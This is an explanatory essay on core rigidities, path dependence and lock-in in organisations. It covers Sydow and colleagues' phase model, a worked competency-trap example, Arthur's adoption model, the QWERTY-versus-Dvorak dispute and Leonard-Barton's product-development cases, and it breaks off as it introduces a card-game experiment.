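# Core Rigidities and Path Dependence: How Accumulated Operating Decisions Limit Later Strategy

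## How operating decisions turn into limits on later choice

Organisations get good at what they do repeatedly. They hire people for it, buy equipment for it and write procedures around it, until they can do it faster and more cheaply than anyone starting fresh. Those same investments can leave them unable to do much else, even after their managers see the need. Management scholars have studied this problem since the 1980s under names such as competency trap, core rigidity and path dependence. Organisations now also hand routine work to AI systems, and nobody yet knows whether this could close off strategic options before the people in charge notice.

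A hypothetical drugstore chain grows by opening copies of one small shop. Nobody chooses a strategy at any single opening. The property team leases another side-street site because it knows how to judge that sort of site, the warehouse loads another van in the usual way, and the new manager gets the same training as the last one. Each opening makes the next small shop cheaper, and a large out-of-town store looks more expensive by comparison because the leases, vans and training are all wrong for it. After some hundreds of openings, the only thing the chain can do at a profit is open another small shop. If customers then move to bigger stores, the managers can see the change in the sales figures but have no other plan that their organisation could carry out. *Overcoming path-dependent dynamic capabilities* (Keller, Konlechner and colleagues, 2022) attributes the bankruptcy of Schlecker, once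 a leader in the German drugstore trade, to excessive copying of outlets.

Each lease in the example is an operating commitment, a routine decision (about a tool, hire, procedure or contract) that makes later decisions of the same kind easier and different ones harder. The chain builds up a core capability, meaning the skills, technical systems, management systems and values that set a firm apart and give it an advantage. That four-part breakdown comes from a 1992 article by Dorothy Leonard-Barton, which AcaWiki's *Core capabilities and core rigidities* summarises. A core rigidity is a core capability that has become an obstacle because the situation now calls for something else. The capability need not have decayed; the chain may be opening small shops better than ever.

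Path dependence is the process in which early choices set off self-reinforcing effects that narrow later choices. Lock-in is its late stage, when a better alternative exists but the organisation cannot readily adopt it.

### From open choice to lock-in

The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur developed the idea of path dependence to explain how one technology comes to dominate a market. In *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009), Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch adapted it to single organisations and divided the process into three phases.

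In the preformation phase people have a wide choice, although the organisation's existing rules and culture make some options more likely than others. Nobody can predict from any one decision where it will lead. Arthur had pictured the trigger as a small, more or less random event. Sydow and colleagues think that is too narrow for organisations, where people often act on purpose. Their example is the contest between two video-cassette formats, VHS and Sony's Beta. Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company behind VHS, made an agreement with the major Hollywood studios to secure films for its format. This was the crucial step in defeating Beta, which Sydow and colleagues regard as the better technology. Such a trigger can be large and deliberate, but nobody plans its long-run consequences.

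The formation phase begins at a critical juncture, when a choice starts to reinforce itself because each repetition brings a benefit that makes another repetition more attractive. One pattern becomes dominant, and the alternatives become harder to adopt, though people can still choose them. In the lock-in phase, the organisation keeps reproducing the pattern even when something more efficient is available, and newcomers have to adopt it too.

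The organisation does well through most of this process. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020), a reply to critics, separates the loss of flexibility from the "rationality shift", the later change of circumstances that turns it into a financial loss. (The paper uses "lock-in" slightly more broadly than the definition above, to mean the point when flexibility is lost, whether or not a better option exists yet.) Flexibility therefore disappears while results are good, so good results are not evidence that an organisation still has options. The paper also claims that the advantage will eventually become a disadvantage. This claim is weaker because it sets no deadline, so no thriving firm could ever count as evidence against it. The more modest claim, that a rigid organisation is exposed if circumstances change, is enough to justify concern.

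### Four ways a practice feeds itself

In a self-reinforcing mechanism, each use of a practice makes the next use more attractive. Sydow and colleagues identify four such mechanisms in organisations.

Coordination effects come from shared rules. When most of a firm's employees keep the same working hours, they can arrange meetings and handovers without asking one another, and each additional person who keeps those hours makes the arrangement more useful. Someone who keeps different hours slows everyone down. The consequences were worse at newspapers, where staff kept following well-tuned common rules for producing a printed paper and so could not take up the opportunities that appeared online.

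Complementarity effects arise when two practices are worth more together than apart. In the simplest case, which economists call economies of scope, doing *x* and *y* together costs less than the total cost of doing them separately: C(x, y) < C(x) + C(y). Factories on Henry Ford's model combined mass production with a strict hierarchy of control and the ready hiring and firing of low-skilled workers. Each element suited the other two, so changing only one made the factory work less well. Such a fit leads to path dependence only if people keep exploiting and extending it. If the fit stays the same, abandoning it is difficult but does not become more difficult over time.

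Learning effects are the ones with numbers attached. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and the Second World War found that labour cost per airframe fell as the total built went up. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, give the usual approximation:

C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>1</sub> × n<sup>−a</sup>

Here C<sub>1</sub> is the labour cost of the first airframe, C<sub>n</sub> is the labour cost of the *n*th, and *a* is a constant that sets the speed of learning. If *a* is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by about a fifth, from 100 for the first airframe to 80 for the second, 64 for the fourth and 51 for the eighth. The savings shrink as more airframes are built, but a factory that changes its method has to start at the top of a new curve. As James March argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the better people become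 at existing procedures, the less attractive it is for them to experiment with others.

Adaptive expectations are based on what people think others will do. A department adopts a fashionable "best practice" because it expects other departments to adopt it and does not want to be the outsider. Douglas McGregor, a management theorist, described a more harmful version in 1960 under the name Theory X. Managers who assume that their staff are lazy impose tight controls, and the staff become passive in response. The managers take this passivity, which they helped to cause, as confirmation of their assumption and tighten the controls further, which repeats the cycle.

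In most organisations, these mechanisms operate together. Keller and colleagues describe product-development groups that, after some early technical success, settle into well-refined, often formally documented ways of working, while coming to share beliefs about which projects, designs and materials deserve priority. Coordination, learning and expectation are all present in these groups, and removing any one would leave the others operating. Sydow and colleagues also allow for loops driven by office politics, blind spots or dislike of uncertainty rather than profit.

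### Room to move, and the rarity of the real thing

Sydow and colleagues argue that lock-in inside an organisation is less than total, for two reasons. A chief executive can order a department to change its procedures, whereas nobody can order the world's typists to change keyboards. People also always interpret a routine as they carry it out. Sydow and colleagues picture the last phase of path dependence as a corridor, in which practice varies within limits while the underlying pattern stays fixed. The drugstore chain, for example, can repaint its shops, change the stock and open on Sundays, but it remains a chain of small copied shops.

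It is less clear how much an order can achieve. Informal habits and unintended effects blunt many orders, and Sydow and colleagues expect most attempts to leave a path by command alone to fail. Some do succeed, though. IESE Insight's *Sunk costs and competitive advantage in the era of digital business*, a business school's summary of research on online platforms, describes how Amazon broke up the single large application its developers depended on. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, threatened to fire anyone who did not enable the change. The new structure led to Amazon Web Services, which became the company's most profitable business. So authority can move an organisation off its path, at least where the person holding it sees the problem early and is willing to face opposition.

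Sydow and colleagues argue that path dependence is "more the exception than the rule". Every decision has a history, so the term would explain nothing if a history were enough to qualify. A researcher has to show that a practice persists although the organisation has a superior alternative it cannot pursue, and then identify the self-reinforcing mechanism behind the persistence. Most routines would fail the second test. Sydow and colleagues concede that when the damage has not yet happened, the researcher cannot prove the case and must build a convincing argument instead. Many warnings about AI-run operations are of this type.

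Some critics find even this restricted theory fatalistic. In 2017, Roy Suddaby and William Foster objected that it treats history as a brute fact and leaves out people's power to change their situation by seeing it differently. Sydow and colleagues answer that a locked-in pattern survives only because people re-enact it every day, and would fade if they stopped. That is a fair reply, but it also shows how little a change of attitude can do alone, since anyone who stops following the common rule before others do is at a disadvantage.

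### Three things that path dependence is not

A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. The drugstore chain paid for its shop fittings last year, and the standard advice is to ignore that payment and compare what each plan will earn from now on. Path dependence can limit a manager's choices even when they follow this advice. They will still find the next small shop more profitable than the first large one, because the firm's skills and contracts lower the small shop's *future* costs.

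Structural inertia is the general tendency of organisations to stay as they are. Scholars who study whole populations of organisations regard it as a by-product of the stable structures that organisations set up to give customers and other outsiders the reliability they want. Those structures also resist change. On this view, every organisation develops inertia, especially as it grows and ages. Path dependence, by contrast, affects only some organisations and requires a self-reinforcing process.

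In escalation of commitment, a project goes wrong from the beginning, and the people responsible keep funding it to justify themselves or save face. A path-dependent practice, by contrast, starts well and stays profitable for a long time. Replacing the manager may end an escalation, but a new manager at the drugstore chain would face the same costs as the old one.

### A competency trap in numbers

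In what Levitt and March call a competency trap, an organisation stays with an inferior method because practice has made it work better than a superior method it hasn't practised. Sensible people can get stuck this way without vanity or miscalculation. Levitt and March were thinking partly of software. An organisation learns which system to use while it is also learning to use it well, so when it compares two systems, it is partly comparing its own skill with each.

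Suppose method A yields 60 units of output on its first use and gains 1 unit with each further use until it reaches 80. Method B yields only 40 on its first use, but gains 2 units with each further use until it reaches 100. An organisation that adopts B at once produces 20 units less than with A on the first use, 19 less on the second, and so on, until both methods yield 80 on the twenty-first. In total, it loses 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 units of output over that period.

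If the organisation first uses A twenty times, A reaches 80, while B, which nobody has practised, still starts at 40. The shortfall is now 40 on the first use, then 38, then 36, and totals 420 before B catches up.

| | Switch at once | Switch after 20 uses of A |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall on the first use of B | 20 | 40 |
| Output lost before B catches up | 210 | 420 |
| Use of B by which the loss is made good | 36th | 47th |
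| Result over 40 uses, against staying with A | +80 | −130 |

The last row is the most important. A board that always plans 40 uses ahead would choose B at the outset but reject it after twenty uses of A, and both decisions would be right. The choice changes because the organisation has become more skilled with A, while B's potential has stayed the same. The 420 units lie entirely in the future, so they are not a sunk cost.

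Because A stops improving at 80, the loss from switching late never exceeds 420, however long the organisation waits. If B gained 4 units per use instead of 2, that loss would fall to 220. Levitt and March likewise note that fast learning within a new routine lowers the risk of a trap, and that an organisation is unlikely to keep an old routine when a new one has far greater potential. But the board in this example knows the level at which each method stops improving, and a real board does not. A real organisation that tries B for a week sees 80 from A and a little over 40 from B, and cannot tell whether B is a bad method or one that needs more practice.

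What it takes to recover an option depends on which mechanism closed it. Sydow and colleagues describe a subsidy that lets the new alternative catch up, which comes to 420 units in the example. They think coordination effects call for a different remedy. In that case, people need assurance more than practice, since each will adopt new rules once certain that the others will too.

### Rigidity as the price of an advantage

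Pankaj Ghemawat, a strategy scholar, argued against keeping every option open in his 1991 book *Commitment*. He had looked at 700 business units and found that nine-tenths of the gap in profitability between those above the average and those below it vanished within ten years, a result he recalls in *Competition and Business Strategy in Historical Perspective*. The advantages that do last, he holds, rest on commitments to durable resources and capabilities that are specific to the firm and hard to buy or sell. If firms could enter and leave a market at no cost, outsiders would enter wherever they saw a profit and compete it away.

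In his review of the book, the economist F. M. Scherer (1992) explained that three things hold a firm to its strategy and also keep imitators out: heavy investment that the firm cannot recover, the delay before the strategy takes full effect, and the inertia that stops people from abandoning it. Some of what looks like rigidity therefore comes with having an advantage at all. Ghemawat himself accepts that capabilities deeply embedded in an organisation can become rigidities when it tries to build new ones.

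Scherer liked the book's idea more than its evidence. The book credits Honda's success in motorcycles to a bold commitment in 1959 to build its own sales channels in the United States, but Yamaha, BMW and Triumph made similar commitments with less success. Its examples come mainly from winners, so they don't show how many firms committed just as firmly and lost. In *When to Burn Your Ships*, published three decades later, Wibbens, Dickler and Folta (2023) expect weaker commitment to hurt a firm's competitive position, but still call it ambiguous whether the gains from flexibility make up for that.

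Ghemawat offers a useful rule that decisions deserve more thought when they would cost more to reverse. He quotes the executive Robert Townsend, who believed that a new car model or the site of a factory deserved long thought and the colour of the coffee cups about three seconds. The rule fails to catch operating commitments that build up through small decisions. The drugstore chain could get out of any one of its leases at small expense, but it could not get out of five hundred, along with the vans and the training. A board that sorts decisions one at a time by what each would cost to reverse will miss this larger commitment, because nobody ever decided on it as a whole.

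### Supplier, method and course

"Lock-in" covers at least three situations, and an organisation can be in one without the others. Supplier lock-in means that it cannot change the provider of a system without heavy cost. Method lock-in means that it cannot return to an earlier way of working because it no longer has the means to do so. Course lock-in means that it cannot change strategic direction because its operations have developed around the current one. In each case, the switching cost is everything the organisation would lose or spend in moving to an alternative, including the output lost while people learn it.

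Suppose an insurer delegates its claims handling to an AI system. If it can replace the AI model with a competitor's in a week, it has almost no supplier lock-in. If it has dismissed its claims handlers and no remaining employee can assess a difficult claim, it has method lock-in, whichever company's model it runs. If it has also dropped every type of policy too complicated for the system, and its pricing and sales force are now set up only for simple policies, it has course lock-in as well. A remedy for one kind of lock-in may not reduce another. Being able to change suppliers easily might even deepen method lock-in, by removing a reason to keep experienced staff in reserve.

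Four questions help tell a real case from a loose use of the term. Which operating decisions accumulated? What made them reinforce one another? Which option did the organisation lose, and what would it take to get it back? When did the people in charge find out?

According to IESE Insight, Booking.com's engineers had not designed the travel platform to list apartments, and by the time the company had made the system flexible enough to do so, it had lost out to Airbnb. The company learned of this limit from a competitor, and had to redesign its system while Airbnb gained a lead. It is much less clear how the early decisions reinforced one another. Platforms become more valuable as more people use them, which explains why Booking.com grew, but not why each new hotel should have made apartments harder to add. Engineers may have kept refining the software for hotels because hotels were what it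 listed. Without evidence of that kind, we can say that an early design badly hurt Booking.com, but path dependence is only a conjecture about why.

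## The typewriter keyboard and the dispute over whether lock-in is real

Nobody has shown how one early decision at Booking.com made the next more likely. The economist Paul David offered such an explanation for QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row. His 1985 article made path dependence famous. In it, David also claimed that the typewriter industry had settled on the wrong layout, which critics could check.

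### How one layout won

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal typebars swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the print. If a bar jammed, every further keystroke printed the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage and noticed. During six years of work on the machine, Sholes rearranged the keys, which had been in alphabetical order, to reduce jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout.

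Little about this machine suggested that its keyboard would become a lasting standard. It cost $125 and sold badly in the depression of the 1870s. At the start of the 1880s, there were perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival inventors were already building typewriters without typebars, so their machines did not need a layout that prevented jams. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to spell over 70 per cent of English words.

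In David's account, touch typing decided the contest in QWERTY's favor. It appeared late in the 1880s, and people adapted it to Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Offices now wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each new QWERTY machine or typist gave others more reason to choose QWERTY. Employers had little reason to teach a different layout, since a typist could take the skill to another firm.

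The cost of changing a machine's keyboard was falling while the cost of retraining typists was rising, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, even though the engineering reason for it was disappearing. No one was in charge of the whole system of manufacturers, offices and typing schools, so no one was responsible for noticing that it was becoming harder to choose another layout.

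David attributes the outcome to three conditions: the keyboard had to match the layout the typist had memorised, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily retrain. The first two resemble the complementarity and coordination effects found inside organisations.

### The point at which everyone chooses A

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already built a model of such a contest, which became widely known through *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time in random order, and each adopts technology A or technology B for good. Half of them belong to a group, R, that naturally prefers A. The other half, S, prefer B. Every earlier adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to the next person. For someone in group S, the payoffs are:

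A: a + s × n<sub>A</sub>

B: b + s × n<sub>B</sub>

Here *a* and *b* are what each technology is worth to that person when nobody else uses it, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters, and *s* is the value that each of them adds. The derivation in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* then takes one step. A member of S gives up B for A when the payoff from A is larger, which means when

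n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub> > (b − a) / s

Suppose people in S prefer B by 3 units, and each adopter of A adds 0.5 units to A's worth for them. The threshold is a lead of 3 / 0.5 = 6 adopters, at which a newcomer from S is indifferent. When A leads by 7, that newcomer values A half a unit more than B. People in R choose A anyway, so from then on every newcomer chooses A and A's lead can only grow.

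Until lock-in, the lead wanders up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. If R's preference for A is as strong as S's preference for B, B can win in the same way, and the contest lasts 49 adopters on average (assuming that indifferent newcomers follow their own taste). Someone who knew everybody's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could not predict which technology would win. After lock-in, a small subsidy to B soon stops working. With A ahead by 7, a subsidy of slightly more than half a unit would persuade a newcomer from S to choose B, but with A ahead by 27 it would take more than 10.5 units. In 2026 researchers adapted Arthur's equation to the delegation of work to AI.

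Arthur also shows when lock-in need not happen. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites are taken, the two technologies share the market. They can also share it if extra adopters stop adding benefits early enough.

So far nobody has made a mistake, since some people prefer A and others prefer B. Arthur changed the payoffs to show that a market could settle on something worse for everyone. Douglas Puffert, who was David's research assistant for the 1985 article, reproduces the new payoffs in *Path Dependence*. A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value to each new adopter rises by 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. B starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. Yet the hundredth adopter receives 19.9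 from A and would have received 33.7 from B if everyone had chosen B. This is close to the competency trap, except that the early adopters would have to make the sacrifice and other people would enjoy the gain.

### Was the other keyboard any better?

David's case that QWERTY was the wrong choice depended on comparing it with a layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey developed in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in 1990 and found the experiments dubious. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak himself wrote the Navy's 1944 study and stood to earn licence fees if the layout caught on.

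The US government ran its own test in the 1950s, when it was considering Dvorak's layout for federal employees. Earl Strong tested 20 typists, found that those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and advised against the change. The sample was small, but Dvorak did not influence the result. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Both estimates are far below the 20 to 40 per cent in the Apple advertisement that David quoted. QWERTY is probably a little worse than the alternatives, but for most people the difference would not justify relearning to type.

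Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that QWERTY was an excellent design. On Sholes's machine, letters with neighbouring typebars follow each other only 146 times in the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine, they would do so 2,358 times. This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the early typewriter, but it doesn't explain why people kept the layout after they had stopped using that typewriter, which is what David wanted to know.

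Galbraith and Kay's better argument is that computer users can now rearrange their keys for free, and hardly any do. But free software removes only some of the obstacles to switching. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes a man who gave up on Dvorak because he would have had to install drivers on every Windows machine he used. That inconvenience would have continued for as long as he used Dvorak, because everyone else types on QWERTY. So David's mechanism still seems to operate, though not much is at stake.

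### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis's second argument is that an early choice can have lasting effects without anyone having passed up a sensible alternative. This argument would hold even if Dvorak's layout were far better. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separates three claims that other economists had treated as one and illustrates them with imagined versions of the contest between VHS and Beta.

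| Degree | What has to be true | How it would apply to VHS and Beta |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but the result is no worse than the alternatives | The formats were equally good and VHS happened to win |
| Second | The result is worse, but nobody could have known this when choosing | Beta turned out to be better after buyers had settled on VHS |
| Third | People knew of a better option that was worth its cost, and did not take it | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each was unaware that the others did |

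Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a failure, because only in that case could people have done better with what they knew at the time. They accuse their opponents of collecting examples of the other two kinds and then drawing conclusions that only the third would support.

They also deny that Beta was the better format for home users. Early Sony cassettes could not hold a whole American football game, and VHS cassettes played for longer. This weakens Sydow and colleagues' account that Beta was superior but lost because VHS's backers had secured Hollywood films. According to Puffert, the rental market for films emerged only after VHS had a strong lead. Films helped VHS drive Beta out of the market, but they do not explain its early lead.

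### Why a better option should find a sponsor

Liebowitz and Margolis expect third-degree cases to be rare because whoever owns the better option can profit from the switch. Under Arthur's second set of payoffs, a company that owned B and could set its price would have to offer the first customer a discount of 6, because that customer would get 10 from A and only 4 from B. The discount shrinks with each customer, and after 20 customers B is worth as much as A with no adopters. By then the company has spent 63 units on discounts, but it can collect up to 948 from the next 80 customers without making B less attractive than A. If it waits until 100 people have adopted A, it must spend about 435 units on discounts before B can compete without them.

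Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology. The calculation also requires the company to know in advance how good B will become. Companies rarely know this about a new technology, and Puffert thinks most well-known cases of path dependence involve such ignorance. Dvorak, however, owned a patent on his layout and promoted it hard for decades. His failure is what one would expect if the layout offered only a small gain.

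Railways offer evidence on both sides of the dispute. North America had six widely used track gauges by the 1870s, but once demand for long-distance traffic grew, companies soon agreed on a standard or merged into larger systems that needed one. British railways, however, kept using very small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Collieries and other traders owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the railways would have had to replace a large share of the wagons before seeing any savings, and too little of the gain would have gone to them. The change came after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

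Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that changing the ownership of the wagons was expensive, and that nobody has shown the gain to be worth it. But their definition counts every obstacle to a switch as a cost, including the difficulty of getting people to agree. That makes third-degree path dependence rare partly by definition, even though a country with bad coal wagons is still worse off than one with good wagons.

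*Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, describes a laboratory test in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded in 2009 that the danger of such lock-in was mostly in theorists' minds. Their result is evidence against the idea that buyers easily get stuck through poor coordination alone. It is less relevant to the coal wagons, because people in a laboratory have no old equipment, divided property rights or years of training to overcome.

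### Making a path, and proving one

In *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, the management scholars Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010) object to path dependence for a different reason. They think it portrays people as victims of chance who wait for an outside shock to free them. In their view, people often start self-reinforcing effects on purpose. Sun Microsystems did this when it promoted its Java programming technology. Microsoft responded by first ignoring Java in public and later embracing it in order to "poison" it. Garud and colleagues also regard every lock-in as temporary. Other recording systems were bound to replace VHS, for example, so whether a technology counts as locked in depends on the length of time considered.

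Sydow and colleagues answered in 2020 that people act throughout the process but have less and less room to do so as it goes on. The Post-it note is a favourite example of path creation, but they would call it a path only if self-reinforcing effects held people to it. They also doubt that people inside a locked-in organisation can often break out without an external shock or an outsider's view of the problem. Garud and colleagues themselves suggest inviting outsiders in, so the remaining disagreement is about how often insiders see the trouble early enough, which neither side has measured.

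Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand accept the idea of path dependence but not the usual evidence for it. In 2010 they argued that historical case studies can't establish whether a path began by chance, whether lock-in has happened, or whether the shock that ended it came from outside. They would instead rely on simulations, experiments and counterfactual models. The QWERTY dispute largely supports their argument. David inferred an accident from much the same history in which Liebowitz and Margolis saw healthy competition and Galbraith and Kay saw clever design.

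Garud and colleagues reply that a simulation involves just as much judgement, because the researcher decides how strong the self-reinforcement is and what counts as a shock. A simulation can show that lock-in is possible under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for a particular firm. Sydow and colleagues recommend simulations and experiments for studying how a path begins, but their 2020 replies concentrate on other criticisms, and they acknowledge that most research on their theory still uses historical cases.

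### Inside one organisation

Most of this dispute is about markets, where many independent buyers make their own choices. An organisation has a hierarchy, and its departments usually cannot choose a different way of working, so each objection carries a different weight there than it does in a market.

A firm should pass up a known and affordable improvement less often than a market does, because its chief executive can order the switch and the whole organisation keeps the gain. Nationalisation had roughly the same effect on the coal wagons by putting them under a single owner.

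But the other half of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, that an owner can profit from bringing about the switch, applies poorly inside a firm. A manager who has devised a better procedure cannot offer it to other departments at a discount and charge them for it later. The manager does the work of testing it, and much of the benefit goes to others. An untried method also has no market price to indicate its value. Many organisations will therefore fall into second-degree path dependence, through choices that were sensible given what anyone knew. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that nobody is to blame for such a choice, but the firm may still go bankrupt, and its managers have reason to ask whether they could have found the better method sooner through a cheap trial.

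It is also unclear how long an order from the top keeps its effect. Sydow and colleagues describe a 2019 computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau that sets hierarchy against self-reinforcing effects. The formal rules dominate at first, but their influence fades and the simulated organisation becomes locked in. Schreyögg is one of the theory's founders, and the result depends on how the researchers set up the simulation, as Garud and colleagues would point out. Amazon's forced change of software structure is a real case in which the order prevailed.

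A case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation where people worked extremely long hours suggests why managers' orders might become less effective. Over time, the organisation adapted its recruitment, project prices and meeting schedules to those hours, and each adjustment strengthened the habit. If a boss simply ordered people home earlier, the firm's prices and schedules would still be based on the longer hours. Path creation is most plausible before such adjustments accumulate. According to Garud and colleagues, the Indian technology company Infosys built in ways of challenging its own entrenched beliefs. Managers have the authority to do this while change is still easy.

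Lock-in is harder to prove inside an organisation. Strong could compare typists' work on two keyboards, but a firm's rejected alternative often exists only on paper. Anyone who says that the firm is stuck with an inferior method has to show that an untried one would have worked better there. Comparison with similar organisations can help. Jing and Benner, whose study Sydow and colleagues cite, followed Chinese makers of military equipment in two regions as they tried to move into civilian production. The firms found the move much easier in the region with more varied institutions. This comparison provides evidence about what keeps firms from changing that no single company's history could provide.

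## Product development teams held back by their companies' strengths

Development projects make it easier to compare a firm's usual methods with an alternative. When a company sets up a team to make something new, the alternative has a budget, a deadline and staff, and a researcher can see where the rest of the company gets in the team's way. Dorothy Leonard-Barton of Harvard Business School drew on twenty such projects for her 1992 article on core rigidities.

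According to AcaWiki, three of her five firms were Ford, Chaparral Steel and Hewlett-Packard, and two were anonymous. Stanford University News Service (1995) describes what is almost certainly the same set of cases. A group of academics and senior executives, worried about the competitiveness of American manufacturing, picked four projects from each of five companies, those three plus Digital Equipment and Eastman Kodak. The projects included an electric arc saw, a high-density disk drive, an antistatic coating for film and the 1989 Lincoln Continental. A manager and an engineer from industry studied each project with a manager and an engineer from academia. They judged it by whether it met its schedule and its technical and business goals, and by how well customers received it.

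### Four parts of a strength

Other scholars had usually described a capability as a bundle of skills, technical systems and management systems. In her abstract, Leonard-Barton adds values, which she thought people often overlooked although the other three are rooted in them. Skills are what employees know how to do. Technical systems are the tools, software and databases that store what a company's people have learned. Management systems determine who gets promoted, who approves spending and what counts as good work. Values determine which kinds of knowledge and people the company takes seriously.

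At Hewlett-Packard, design engineers had the highest status. This attracted good engineers and gave them room to pursue their ideas, but it also made other departments easy to ignore. Leonard-Barton describes how marketing staff tested early prototypes of the DeskJet, an inexpensive printer, with people in shopping malls and returned with a list of changes. The engineers accepted only a few. Then they went to the malls themselves, heard the same complaints from shoppers, and made most of the other changes. The company nearly missed the chance to design a printer around what ordinary buyers wanted, but it caught the problem while the printer was still a prototype and could be changed inexpensively.

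A British study shows all four parts working against a new product. In *Persistent Innovation Barriers, and How to Breach Them with Projects*, Sapsed, Bessant and colleagues followed 28 innovation projects in seven organisations, from a whisky distiller to a public health service. One organisation, which they call SimCo, built customised simulators for military and civilian customers. Then training on ordinary personal computers became good enough to attract some of those customers, and new competitors could enter the market with little investment. Many people at SimCo still thought of their business as supplying simulators. The table arranges the case under Leonard-Barton's four headings.

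| Dimension | What SimCo had | What computer-based training required |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Simulator engineering | Educational psychology and courseware design |
| Technical systems | Large custom-built machines | Lessons that run on ordinary computers |
| Management systems | No standard analysis of what customers needed to learn | Such an analysis for every new contract |
| Values | A belief that the firm sold simulators | A belief that it sold training |

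SimCo's managers learned of the problem when cheaper products were already winning over major customers. To respond, the firm had to recruit specialists in fields it knew little about and build a new team around them. SimCo is a good example of a core rigidity, but it is not a proven case of path dependence because Sapsed and colleagues do not show that each simulator contract made the next one more attractive.

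### Why values change last

Leonard-Barton thought that technical systems were the easiest of the four dimensions for a company to change, followed by management systems, then skills, then values. Each is less visible than the one before and less likely to be written down. A company can replace a machine by ordering another. It can rewrite a promotion rule, although this affects more people. Skills take years to build, and much of what a skilled person knows is hard to put into words. Values are harder still to change because employees rarely experience them as choices. An engineer who discounts a report from marketing, for example, probably considers this good engineering judgement.

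Values also influence how people use a company's skills and systems. If a company hires market researchers but its engineers still decide whose evidence counts, the new skill has little effect on the product. SimCo's experience fits this account. The managers who wanted computer-based training had to argue for it through working papers, conferences and presentations, because colleagues first had to accept that simulators were only one way to train someone. But the ranking of dimensions by how hard they are to change is Leonard-Barton's interpretation of her cases, and nobody measured how long each one took to change. The DeskJet engineers changed their minds after some visits to shopping malls, though they may have believed the shoppers without valuing marketing any more than before.

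### Four ways a clash can end

Leonard-Barton found four outcomes when a project conflicted with an established capability. Some companies abandoned the project. In others, the team returned to the old way of working and produced something with little of the novelty the company had asked for. The third outcome was reorientation, in which the project moved away from the established capability. The fourth was isolation, in which managers separated the team from the rest of the company to keep it free of the usual rules and habits.

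A return to the old way is probably the hardest of these for a board to notice. An abandoned project leaves a gap in the product plan, but a team that has slipped back into familiar methods still delivers something, perhaps even on time. The board may take this as evidence that the company can do new things, even though the team failed to do so.

Isolating a team protects its new work but does not change the rest of the company. Sapsed and colleagues recommend isolation mainly for old, stubborn problems that staff have learned to live with. They found that familiar routines could help a company move into a new field. At SimCo, for example, presentations helped by conveying an unwelcome message in a form that staff were used to. For the next version of an existing product, ordinary routines were usually enough. A company that isolates every ambitious project may therefore lose useful help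 from the rest of its organisation.

### How far twenty cases go

Twenty cases are enough to show that one capability can both help and hinder development within the same company, in businesses as different as steel and computers, but not how often this happens. The group that chose the projects included executives from the companies. All five companies were large or successful enough to have strengths worth studying, so the sample has no weak firms for comparison. Four projects from one company also share its managers and culture, which makes them less informative than four from separate companies.

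Hindsight is also a danger. A researcher who looks for the cause of a project's trouble among the company's strengths can make almost any strength fit. A stricter test would be to name the likely rigidity before the project starts and then see whether the trouble appears there. Later scholars mostly did not take this up. AcaWiki counts nearly 3,000 citations in the article's first 18 years but notes that most authors cite it as a disclaimer acknowledging that capabilities have a bad side. *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development* (Huang and Fukushima, 2016) likewise says that later studies pay too little attention to the four dimensions.

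### Pairs of players who kept their first routine

In an experiment, unlike in a case study, the researcher decides who learns which method. Egidi and Narduzzo (1997), in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, used the card game Target The Two, which Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan had invented to study how routines form.

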